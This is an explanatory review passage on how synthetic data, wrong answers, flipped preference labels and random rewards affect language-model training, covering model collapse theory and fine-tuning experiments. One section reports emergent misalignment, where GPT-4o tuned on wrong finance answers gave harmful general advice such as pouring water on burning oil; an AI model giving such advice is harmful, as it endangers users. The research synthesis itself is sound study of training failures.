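Dey and Donoho show that the limit of π²/6 extends beyond linear regression to exponential families when the dataset is large, even though the real share of the data falls to 1/k by round k. An accumulating model ends up with 64% more error than its starting model. But after 100 rounds, it has trained on 100 times as much data as the first fit. If all of that data had been real, the error would have fallen to a hundredth of the first fit's, so the accumulating model has about 163 times the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026),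 in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse by this kind of comparison, as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give.

Accumulation also worked less well in one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, where image-generating models kept getting worse, though much more slowly than under replacement. The researchers did not settle why.

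### When accumulation is enough

Dey and Donoho's proof fixes the number of rounds and then lets the amount of data per round grow without limit. That doesn't settle what happens with a limited amount of data and a real share that keeps falling. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, fill this gap for maximum likelihood with accumulating data. Their conditions are close to the textbook ones for maximum likelihood on real data:

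- Different parameter values give different distributions, all of which allow the same set of outcomes, and the true parameters do not lie on the edge of the permitted range.
- Near the true parameters, the log-probability of any example changes smoothly as the parameters change. (Its first derivatives are rarely large, and its second and third derivatives have fixed limits.)
- The data carry information about every parameter. In technical terms, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix stays above a positive constant near the true parameters.

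Under these conditions, the model after T rounds satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

distance from the true parameters ≤ C · √(log(4d/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of samples per round, d is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The number of rounds, T, affects only the requirement that n be at least c(log T + 1)² · log²(7dT/δ), where c is another constant. This minimum grows slowly with T, increasing less than sixteenfold from a thousand rounds to a million.

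Barzilai and Shamir also construct families of distributions that violate the conditions. In these families, maximum likelihood still converges on the truth as the sample grows, provided the data are real. For any chosen sample size, there is a family in which the first model is an excellent approximation but the second, trained on the real data plus the first model's output, has a fixed chance of being a bad one. Another family can be built so that collapse eventually happens at every sample size and collecting more data per round delays it arbitrarily little. Therefore, neither keeping the original data nor starting with a very good model guarantees that later models will be accurate.

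Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The last condition is the hardest to accept, because many changes to the parameters of a large network do not affect its output, and the data contain no information about those changes.

### One per cent of synthetic data and one real data point

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study a single round of training. They mix real and synthetic examples, fit a linear regression and test it on real data. The synthetic examples follow a formula whose coefficients differ from the real ones, and the difference does not shrink as the dataset grows. The test error then has the two usual parts, which fade as data grows, and a third part that approaches

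(synthetic share)² × (squared difference between the coefficients)

The amount of data does not enter this expression, so the error stops falling once it gets down to this level.

Suppose that 1% of the height records come from a source whose mean is 10 cm too high. As records are added, the estimated mean then approaches a value 0.1 cm above the true mean. With 10,000 records, chance alone produces an error of about that size, so the bad records hardly matter. With a million records, the error from chance is only 0.01 cm, but the estimate is still 0.1 cm too high.

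Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as their example of a harmful share, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with 0.1%. The theorem covers any share that doesn't shrink to zero, so neither number is a threshold. Reducing the share from 1% to 0.1% makes the remaining error 100 times smaller. Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the error only if their weight approaches zero. The harm is generally greater for larger models when the two formulas differ a lot, although the theory predicts that this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

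The theorem defines synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so it would apply equally to human data with systematic measurement errors. It also assumes that the generator doesn't improve. In the accumulation results, each generator has learned from real data, so its mismatch with the real distribution shrinks as the number of samples per round increases.

Jangjoo and colleagues' result has almost the opposite set-up. Their model retrains for ever, and in each round it learns from M samples of its own plus m samples from an outside source. A model with no outside data loses its variety, as described above. With outside data, the parameters θ keep fluctuating, and for large M their long-run distribution is proportional to

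p₀(θ)^(2u) · exp(−2m · D(θ))

where D(θ) measures how badly the model matches the outside source (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The exponent u is 1 if the fit also uses a prior p₀, a built-in preference for some parameter values, and 0 if it doesn't. Collapse corresponds to cases in which this expression does not define a proper distribution. In several models, m = 1 is enough to avoid that. M is absent from the formula because the random error and the pull of the outside point both shrink in proportion to 1/M, so one real point can hold its own against a million synthetic ones. The point has to be there in every round, however.

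An estimate can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. Suppose the statistician knows the standard deviation and estimates only the mean, using 100 synthetic heights and one real one in each round. A direct calculation shows that her error settles at about 7 cm, no better than if she had averaged two real measurements. Her first fit, to 100 real people, had an error of about 1 cm. The one real height per round prevents collapse, but it leaves a much larger error than the 0.1 cm of the estimate that suffers from strong model collapse.

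A prior can preserve variety with even less connection to the truth. Without outside data (m = 0), the formula reduces to the square of the prior, which does not depend on the data that the first model learned from. A prior also does not always work. In the Poisson model, which describes counts, the prior that Jangjoo and colleagues chose could not stop the average count from falling to zero, but adding one outside data point per round could.

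Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculate what a given share of fresh real data does for accuracy. Their model learns the probability of each possible next token, and every round replaces the old data with a new mixture. With n samples per round and a constant real share α, the squared error settles at

first model's error / (1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²)

With n = 1,000 samples per round, the error ends up 1.3 times as large as the first model's if half of the data are real, 5.2 times as large with 10% real data, 48 times with 1% and about 330 times with 0.1%, which is one real sample per round on average. With a fixed sample size, no later model can be expected to have a lower error than the first. If the sample size grows without limit and the share of real data stays above some positive level, the error falls to zero.

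### Competing meanings of collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the literature uses "model collapse" in at least four ways: error grows without limit, output narrows to one or a few kinds, output drifts towards uniformity, or artefacts from earlier models are amplified. Even the definitions that refer only to error differ. The table applies five definitions to one case, estimating a mean from accumulating data, after 100 rounds.

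| Work | Collapse means that | Has the accumulating model collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | error grows without limit over the rounds | No, it stays below 1.64 times the first fit's |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | the model can produce only a few outcomes | No, its output keeps its spread |
| Bakshi and Chakraborty | error ends up above the first model's | Yes, by 64% |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | error stops falling as the dataset grows | Yes, 100 times the data has not reduced it |
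| Wu and colleagues | error is far above that from as much real data | Yes, it is about 163 times as large |

Bakshi and Chakraborty define collapse by comparing the model with its starting model, and Wu and colleagues define it by comparing the model with a clean baseline. Only Jangjoo and colleagues define it in terms of variety. A claim that a training scheme "avoids collapse" is therefore hard to interpret without the definition, and it may not be about accuracy at all.

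### Fresh real data and the speed of learning

On the web, old text remains available while people and models both keep adding more. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse this case under the name contaminated recursive training. Each round adds new real data and new output from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything so far. Let α be the real share of each new batch, and suppose that with purely real data the error would fall as t^(−p) after t rounds. With contamination, apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α, the error falls at least as fast as

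t^(−min(p, α))

The exponent is α because the synthetic part of each batch copies the current error back into the dataset, and only the real part dilutes it. If the dataset grows by 1%, the inherited error shrinks by about α%. For averages and many other simple estimates, p is 1/2, so a real share above one half does not lower the exponent, although the error may still be larger by a constant factor. At a real share of 10%, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many on clean data. With no fresh real data, the exponent is zero, which fits the plateau Gerstgrasser and colleagues found.

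The rates in Wang and colleagues' simulations, which used three kinds of model and ran for 2,000 rounds each, broadly matched the formula. They also fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds. On purely synthetic text, the variety of word sequences fell almost to zero and the model got steadily worse at predicting real text. With 10% real text, variety largely held up and prediction kept improving. This test is only loosely related to the theorem, because they kept training one model on each new batch instead of refitting it to all the data. Neither measure shows whether the model's statements are true.

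The theorem itself concerns the distance between the model's output and the real distribution, so it covers both spread and average error. It requires a measure of distance with certain mathematical properties, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual training loss of language models does not directly meet the requirements. They also leave out the selection and editing that text goes through before it reaches a training set. (A verifier that filters synthetic text would change the results as well.)

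Language models also learn from one another's output. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network in which arrows run from each model to those that train on its text. Errors stay under control if a path of arrows leads from a stable source to every model that contributes to the training data, directly or through others. Natural data are a stable source, and so is a model that never changes, since its errors don't grow. A single contributor without such a path can cause collapse. In their example, a model collapses when it learns from both a stable source and a model that trains only on itself.

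All these convergence results assume that the fresh data come from the distribution the model is supposed to learn. Wang and colleagues show that if the real data have a constant bias, the model converges on the biased distribution at the same rate. If the bias fades as t^(−q), the error falls at the slowest of the three rates p, q and α. For a language model, "real" data means text that people wrote, including their misconceptions. When α limits the rate, a larger share of human text makes the model converge on those misconceptions sooner.

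## Experiments with known errors in answers and preference labels

In theory, a model can learn well from data with many random errors, whereas systematic errors on one kind of question do lasting damage. Researchers can test this by deliberately adding errors to training data. Because they know which answers or labels are wrong, they can raise the share of errors, keep everything else the same, and attribute any loss of accuracy to the errors. But they have to invent the errors, and real raters and models may make mistakes on quite different questions.

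### Wrong answers in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on questions and answers about code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10% to 90% had wrong answers. Three experts had sorted the answers into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong, and each training set contained only one kind of wrong answer. A language model graded the tuned models' answers to new questions, up to 100 per subject, on a scale from "excellent" to "dangerous". The table shows the share of answers graded poor or dangerous after training with obviously wrong answers.

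| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

The paper's abstract puts the danger zone at 10–25% wrong answers, which it says "dramatically degrade" performance. Its results section calls the effect of the same shares insignificant, and on this measure the results section is right. Bad answers become common somewhere between 25% and 75%. (With 100 questions per subject, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.)

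GPT-4o without fine-tuning received the top grade, "excellent", for 89 of 97 finance answers, while the model trained with 10% wrong answers received it for only 16 of 99. But the count then stayed almost level, at 14 with 25% wrong answers and 17 with 50%. If the errors had caused the drop, five times as many errors should have made it worse. A likelier cause is fine-tuning itself, which may have taught the model to write shorter or plainer answers. A model trained on 6,000 correct answers would settle the question, but Ouyang, T and Jin did not train one. The point marked "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so their threshold of 10–25% does not rest on a comparison with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

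Subtly wrong answers did less measurable damage. When they made up half of the training set, the judge graded no finance, health or law answers as poor or dangerous. At 75%, it graded 6% of finance answers, 22% of health answers and 10% of law answers that way. A subtly wrong answer usually contains much that is correct, so a model that imitates it may learn fewer falsehoods. The judge may also have missed subtle errors in the tuned models' answers, in which case the damage was greater than measured.

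The steep rise beyond one half is roughly what the theory of random errors predicts. However, the test conditions favoured this result because the models always output the most probable next token, whereas chat assistants usually sample their tokens.

Training on wrong answers about one subject also affected the model's answers about others. Asked a general question, a model trained mostly on wrong finance answers recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. The judge rated 38.9% of responses to such questions as harmful when 90% of the finance training answers were subtly wrong, and 22.5% when the same share were obviously wrong. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment. It disappeared once at least half of the training answers were correct, and it never appeared after training on insecure or faulty code.

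### Wrong answers in small models

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, ran a broader test on 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They started with 11,265 cleaned instructions and replaced the answers to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them. In one version, each replacement was the answer to a different question. In another, a language model wrote a fluent answer that contradicted the right one. They used these two versions on the 12 models that had already learned to follow instructions.

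Answers borrowed from other questions resemble random errors, since no one wrong answer recurs. Average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero as the share of borrowed answers rose to 100%. Answers that contradict the truth are closer to systematic errors, because they are all wrong in the same way. Only about 70% of the models' answers followed this pattern, and accuracy stayed near 25% even when the share of contradicting answers was high.

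Scaria and colleagues also found that larger and more capable models learned these patterns more readily, which they call a "capability curse". This may be because a model must know the right answer to contradict it reliably. If so, low accuracy in these runs means that the model has learned to answer against its knowledge, not that it has lost that knowledge.

In two further versions, the training answers were correct but written backwards, either letter by letter or word by word. When a quarter of the answers were reversed by letter, measured accuracy fell almost to zero. This may overstate the loss, because Scaria and colleagues reversed the models' output before grading it. If they reversed every output, a correct answer written forwards would have become gibberish and been marked wrong.

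Like the GPT-4o study, this experiment used the model without further training as its baseline. A small drop in accuracy at a 25% error rate could therefore come from the fine-tuning rather than the errors, but the drops at high error rates are too large for this to matter.

### Errors inherited from synthetic answers

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) is a case study of errors that got into training data by accident. Hosen trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on 2,274 conversations between students and an adviser on studying abroad. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, had written all of them. Automatic checks confirmed that every conversation had the right format, but nothing checked the facts. Hosen later had another language model assess 40 randomly chosen training answers, with outside sources for the disputed claims. Eleven contained a clear factual error, and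 16 did on a looser count. Because the sample was small, the true share of clear errors could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 43%.

In a blind comparison on 50 held-out questions, a judge model chose the original model's answer 23 times and the tuned model's nine times. Hosen checked the most sensitive disputed answers against official sources and found four where the tuned model's answer was confidently wrong and the original model's was not. Each of the four errors resembled one in the training data. For example, international students in Australia generally cannot join Medicare, the public health scheme, but a training answer gave a waiting period of 12 months, and the tuned model's answer gave one of at least six months.

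The tuned model's answers also moved closer to the held-out reference answers, because Gemini had written those too. A developer who measured only this similarity would have concluded that training improved the model.

The case suggests, but does not prove, that the wrong answers caused the decline. The model's errors are of the same kind as those in its training data but do not match them word for word, and Hosen searched for the matches after finding the model's mistakes. Models from a single family judged both the tuned model and the training data, and no person checked their verdicts. Hosen did not test whether the tuned model also got worse on topics where its training answers were correct, which would have been decisive.

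### True but unfamiliar facts

That missing test matters because fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge even when every answer is correct. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that learn new facts during fine-tuning start to give wrong answers to questions they used to get right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause.

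The researchers sorted simple questions about facts from Wikipedia, such as the capital of a country, by whether the model already knew the answers. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts and tested it on a separate set of familiar ones.

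Qwen 2.5 1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) learned the question format within one or two passes through the data, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model memorised the unfamiliar facts. When the training set contained only familiar facts, accuracy ended at 96%. This control makes the result stronger than most, because both models learned the same task from correct answers but only one had to learn new facts.

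A drop in accuracy after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that the training answers are wrong. Hosen's training data contained many specific scholarships, scores and visa rules that Mistral-7B had probably not learned before, so training on new facts might explain some of the decline. It would not easily explain why the model's new errors resembled the errors in the data.

### Why new facts displace old ones

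Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might run out of capacity, it might learn to answer confidently whether or not it had learned the fact, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To test these explanations separately, they trained the model on the countries of invented places. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

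The model memorised all the invented places, even when there were a million. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak when the million invented places had name-like names, but by no more than 4 points when they had identifiers instead. Limited capacity or a habit of answering confidently should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, so the result supports interference as the explanation. With 10,000 places, names that were part identifier caused intermediate losses. The model forgot more when the invented names were closer to real cities in its internal representations.

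A simple model of memory gives the reason. Suppose a matrix turns the internal representation of a place, k, into a score for each country. One training step on a new place with answer a then changes the score of any country y for Milan by about

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the output directions for the two countries, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Each angle bracket is an inner product, which is large when its two vectors point the same way. Training the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to how similar the model's representations of the two places are. Training on an identifier produces an equally strong update towards Greece, but the identifier's representation is less similar to Milan's.

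Over M new facts, the random part of these pushes grows roughly as η√(S/d), where d is the number of dimensions and S is M times the average squared similarity. The model forgets a fact when the disturbance from these pushes exceeds the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. It should therefore forget weakly held facts first, which would reduce accuracy on rare cases. The main experiments covered only facts that the model knew firmly, so its total loss of knowledge may have been larger than measured.

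The formula correctly predicts the order of the losses within each experiment but not their relative sizes across experiments. The average similarity to real cities was 0.45 for the identifiers and 0.71 for the name-like places. Based on these averages, a million identifiers have about 40 times the S of 10,000 name-like places, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts which facts cause more forgetting, not how much more.

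These runs also show how easily fine-tuning can implant false statements, since Bergadena does not exist. But the researchers tested only whether the model could repeat the invented countries in the format used in training. A model might do this without relying on the false claim in other contexts. Measuring how deeply a model believes an implanted claim would require testing whether it draws conclusions from the claim and whether it gives the claim up when challenged.

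### Two remedies for lost knowledge

The first remedy is to update only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and freeze the rest of the network. In the test with familiar and unfamiliar facts, a model trained this way still learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out facts was 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it learned only 1% of the unfamiliar facts, so this remedy suits developers who want to teach a task rather than new information.

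The second, self-distillation, allows new facts in. The model first trains for one pass on familiar facts, and the developer saves a copy. Training then continues on all the data with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (divergence from the copy's predictions)

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With this penalty, held-out accuracy ended at 91%, about two points below its peak, and the model learned almost as many of the new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. Penalties on changes to the parameters left accuracy between only 78% and 84%, presumably because a small change in the parameters can still make a large difference to an answer.

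Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. They measured accuracy on held-out facts and the share of responses that a model judge preferred in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Changes in accuracy are relative to each run's starting point.

| Training | Final factual accuracy | Change from the start | Responses preferred |
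|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.795 | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 0.852 | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.860 | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any run, 0.869, but only 2.6 points below its own starting accuracy. The 7.4-point gap includes gains that the model made early in training and then lost. The judge liked the model's responses much more after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the model had become less accurate, so the judge's approval again did not reveal the drop in accuracy. A language model wrote the Alpaca answers, and some may be false, so unlike the first experiment, this test does not separate unfamiliar facts from wrong ones.

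Neither remedy involves checking whether an answer is true. A model that learns new facts through self-distillation would presumably learn false ones just as well. Training only the attention layers might stop the model from learning false facts as well as true ones, but these experiments did not test that.

### Swapped choices that raters did not notice

Errors in preference labels differ from wrong answers because a label records only a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone else has changed their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. In four of the comparisons, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better.

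The participants objected to the swapped responses in only 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus, but then praised the swapped response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness" and had already found it in choices between faces and in moral opinions.

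Of the written explanations, 42 fitted the swapped response, 69 fitted the participant's original choice, and 71 were too vague to tell. In those 69 cases, people still remembered their reasons but didn't notice that the page showed a different response.

Participants missed 91% of the swaps, but this figure does not measure how often real preference labels are wrong, because ordinary labelling software does not swap people's choices. The page also showed only one response, which made the swap harder to spot. The experiment does suggest that asking raters to justify their choices would catch few recording errors, and that many of these preferences were weak to begin with. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when choosing at random would give about 50%.

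Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the resistance depended on the model's earlier explanation still being in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the user instead openly disagreed and argued for the other response, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

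### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In a separate experiment, Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs and trained two reward models on the resulting data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). Wu left the labels in the 8,552 test pairs unchanged.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks as the label does. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of training labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level. The average margin between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, as the theory of flipped preferences predicts. It had halved by a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. A perfectly fitted model's margin should halve by about 25%, so Gemma's figure suggests that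 a single pass through the data was not enough to reach the best fit.

The model trained with 10% of the labels flipped ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. This is a better sign of damage than the shrinking margin, which Wu treats as hidden damage, because a smaller margin need not change the ranking. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Two clean models trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels may not account for all of the difference.

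The flips also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 for the model trained without flips and 0.29 for the model trained with 30% of labels flipped. At 50%, where the labels contain no information about quality, longer responses still tended to rank higher. Without that information, any bias the model starts with or picks up by chance can decide the ranking.

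Even the clean condition contained errors. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time, so Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong. If 12.5% of labels are wrong and a random 10% of all labels are then flipped, the share of wrong labels rises to 20%. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding errors to a dataset that already has some, and flipping the first 10% of labels might do more or less harm in a dataset without errors.

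### From flipped labels to the final model

Wu tested how corrupted reward models affect a model's answers using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For 200 prompts, each reward model chose from up to 64 responses, and the clean reward model then scored the choices. The clean model's own choices scored 0.335 points higher than a random choice, but this improvement shrank to about zero when the reward model doing the choosing had been trained with 50% of its labels flipped. The corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising as N grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

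The clean reward model did best partly because the same model scored the responses. It agreed with the human labels in only about two thirds of test pairs, so a high score from it is weak evidence that a response is better, let alone true. Best-of-N also leaves the model that writes the responses unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning would let that model adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

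In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of responses, and treated its labels as correct. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, then used DPO to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

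Below 30% noise, each extra ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Im and Li later derived a curve with this shape, nearly flat at first and bending downward at high noise. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won fewer than half, so training did some harm. Training on noisy labels was therefore usually better than no training, but it became worse than training on uncorrupted labels at much lower noise levels.

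Gao and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the damage. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help, nor did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing the pairs on which the judge was least confident helped when the errors fell mostly on close comparisons, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because the flips were just as common among the confident pairs. The confidence values came from the perfect judge, which no developer has, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller.

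### Errors on a graded scale

Some datasets also record how much better one response is than the other. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, built a reward model for such data that learns where one level of preference ends and the next begins. They trained it on labels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), after altering a share of them by either moving the label one level up or down or replacing it with a level chosen at random. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs.

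| Labels altered | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level moves systematic and conclude that the model is robust to systematic bias. But each move was equally likely to go up or down, so over many labels the moves cancel, as random errors do. A single move also cannot reverse a preference, since +1 becomes either 0 or +2. A rater who always overstates preferences by one level, or always favours the response on the left, would be a much harder test. The highest score came from the run with every label moved, which suggests that chance differences between runs are a few points.

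The paper also describes performance with 25% random labels as matching the clean result. Accuracy on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, was 65.5% with the random labels and 65.4% with clean labels, but on RewardBench it was 3.9 points lower with the random labels. A random replacement reverses a clear preference in three out of seven cases, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of clear preferences. Noise rates in studies of graded labels are therefore not directly comparable with the share of flipped labels in the other experiments.

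### Errors on close and clear comparisons

The same number of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage depending on which pairs are mislabeled. In two further tests, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest score margins in one test and the largest in the other. Flipping the small-margin pairs almost eliminated the reward signal, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. After the large-margin flips, it ranked 23% differently, slightly more than the 20% after random flips.

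Gao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Two of their three kinds of noise also affected mostly close pairs, but all three did similar harm at any given noise rate. The results probably differ because Wu's errors were more concentrated. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the better response was still more likely to win even among the closest pairs, so most labels there were still correct. Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs, which left no correct ones to offset the errors.

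That explains why flipping the close pairs did harm, but not why flipping the clear ones had so little effect, since Wu flipped all of those as well. Wu suggests that a reward model learns most from close pairs. However, a flipped clear pair should also cause a large update, because its label contradicts a ranking that the model would otherwise predict confidently. The cause is still unknown, and the result comes from a single dataset.

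Real raters probably err more often on close pairs, but seldom on all of them, so Gao and colleagues' noise is the more realistic of the two in that respect. It leaves out errors that raters share, such as a preference for confident wrong answers. None of these preference experiments added shared errors, so the tolerance they found for 30% or 40% noise is not evidence that training also tolerates a shared misconception.

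## Experiments with wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on a wrong answer can teach a model something it would never have written itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers, so a wrong reward can only favour some of its own answers over others. Experiments in 2025 suggested that wrong rewards therefore do almost no harm, but researchers still disputed this in 2026.

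### Gains from random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. Several of the rewards had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right. The table shows how much each reward raised accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | +29.1 points |
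| Matching a wrong answer that the model had produced earlier | +24.1 points |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each answer) | +21.4 points |
| Using the expected format | +13.8 points |

These rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so Shao and colleagues doubted that the training had taught Qwen any mathematics. They thought it had brought out useful habits from pre-training, such as writing a short program while reasoning, without running it. The share of Qwen's answers that contained code rose from 65% to over 90%.

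A coin toss favours no answer, so it is not obvious why it should move the model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues' explanation is a safety feature called clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. For each token, it tracks the ratio ρ between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ) · A)

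where A is the advantage and clip(ρ) replaces any ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, with the nearest edge of the band. Inside the band, random positive and negative advantages cancel out on average. Above it, only negative advantages still have an effect, and they push the probability down. Below it, only positive advantages do, and they push it up.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the effect of clipping depends on a token's probability, using limits 20% above and below it. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit has an effect, so the average push can only be upward. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pushes it back from both. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

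### Memorised test problems

Qwen may have memorised the answers it was already likely to write. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the missing text for more than half of them. It also answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. With only the first 40% of each problem, Qwen still answered 41.2% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of newly released problems, it reconstructed none from the first 60% and answered 2% correctly.

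To test rewards on problems that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions. One of the five-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which equals about 8586.0004. A model almost never gets every decimal right, so they replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a graded one that depends on how close the answer is. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the Qwen model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any small gains faded as the problems got longer. With inverted rewards, which gave the most credit to the worst answers, performance collapsed quickly.

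Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation, not general mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The first claim is well supported, but their arithmetic test does not fully establish the second. Being new to the model is not the only way that long decimal calculations differ from competition problems. A model can't get them right by writing code without running it, so the coding habit that Shao and colleagues describe would help much less here, even if the model had memorised none of the competition problems.

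The measured starting accuracy also understated what the model could do. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question, substantially reduced the original model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to what it could do without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao and colleagues' team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, close to the gain from random rewards, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat improvements that need no training before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

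### Later work on random rewards

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Checking the Checkers* describes an argument that clipping is too weak to carry a learning signal and that stronger models gain from random rewards whether or not they are Qwen models. If non-Qwen models also gain, memorisation by Qwen models cannot fully explain the gains.

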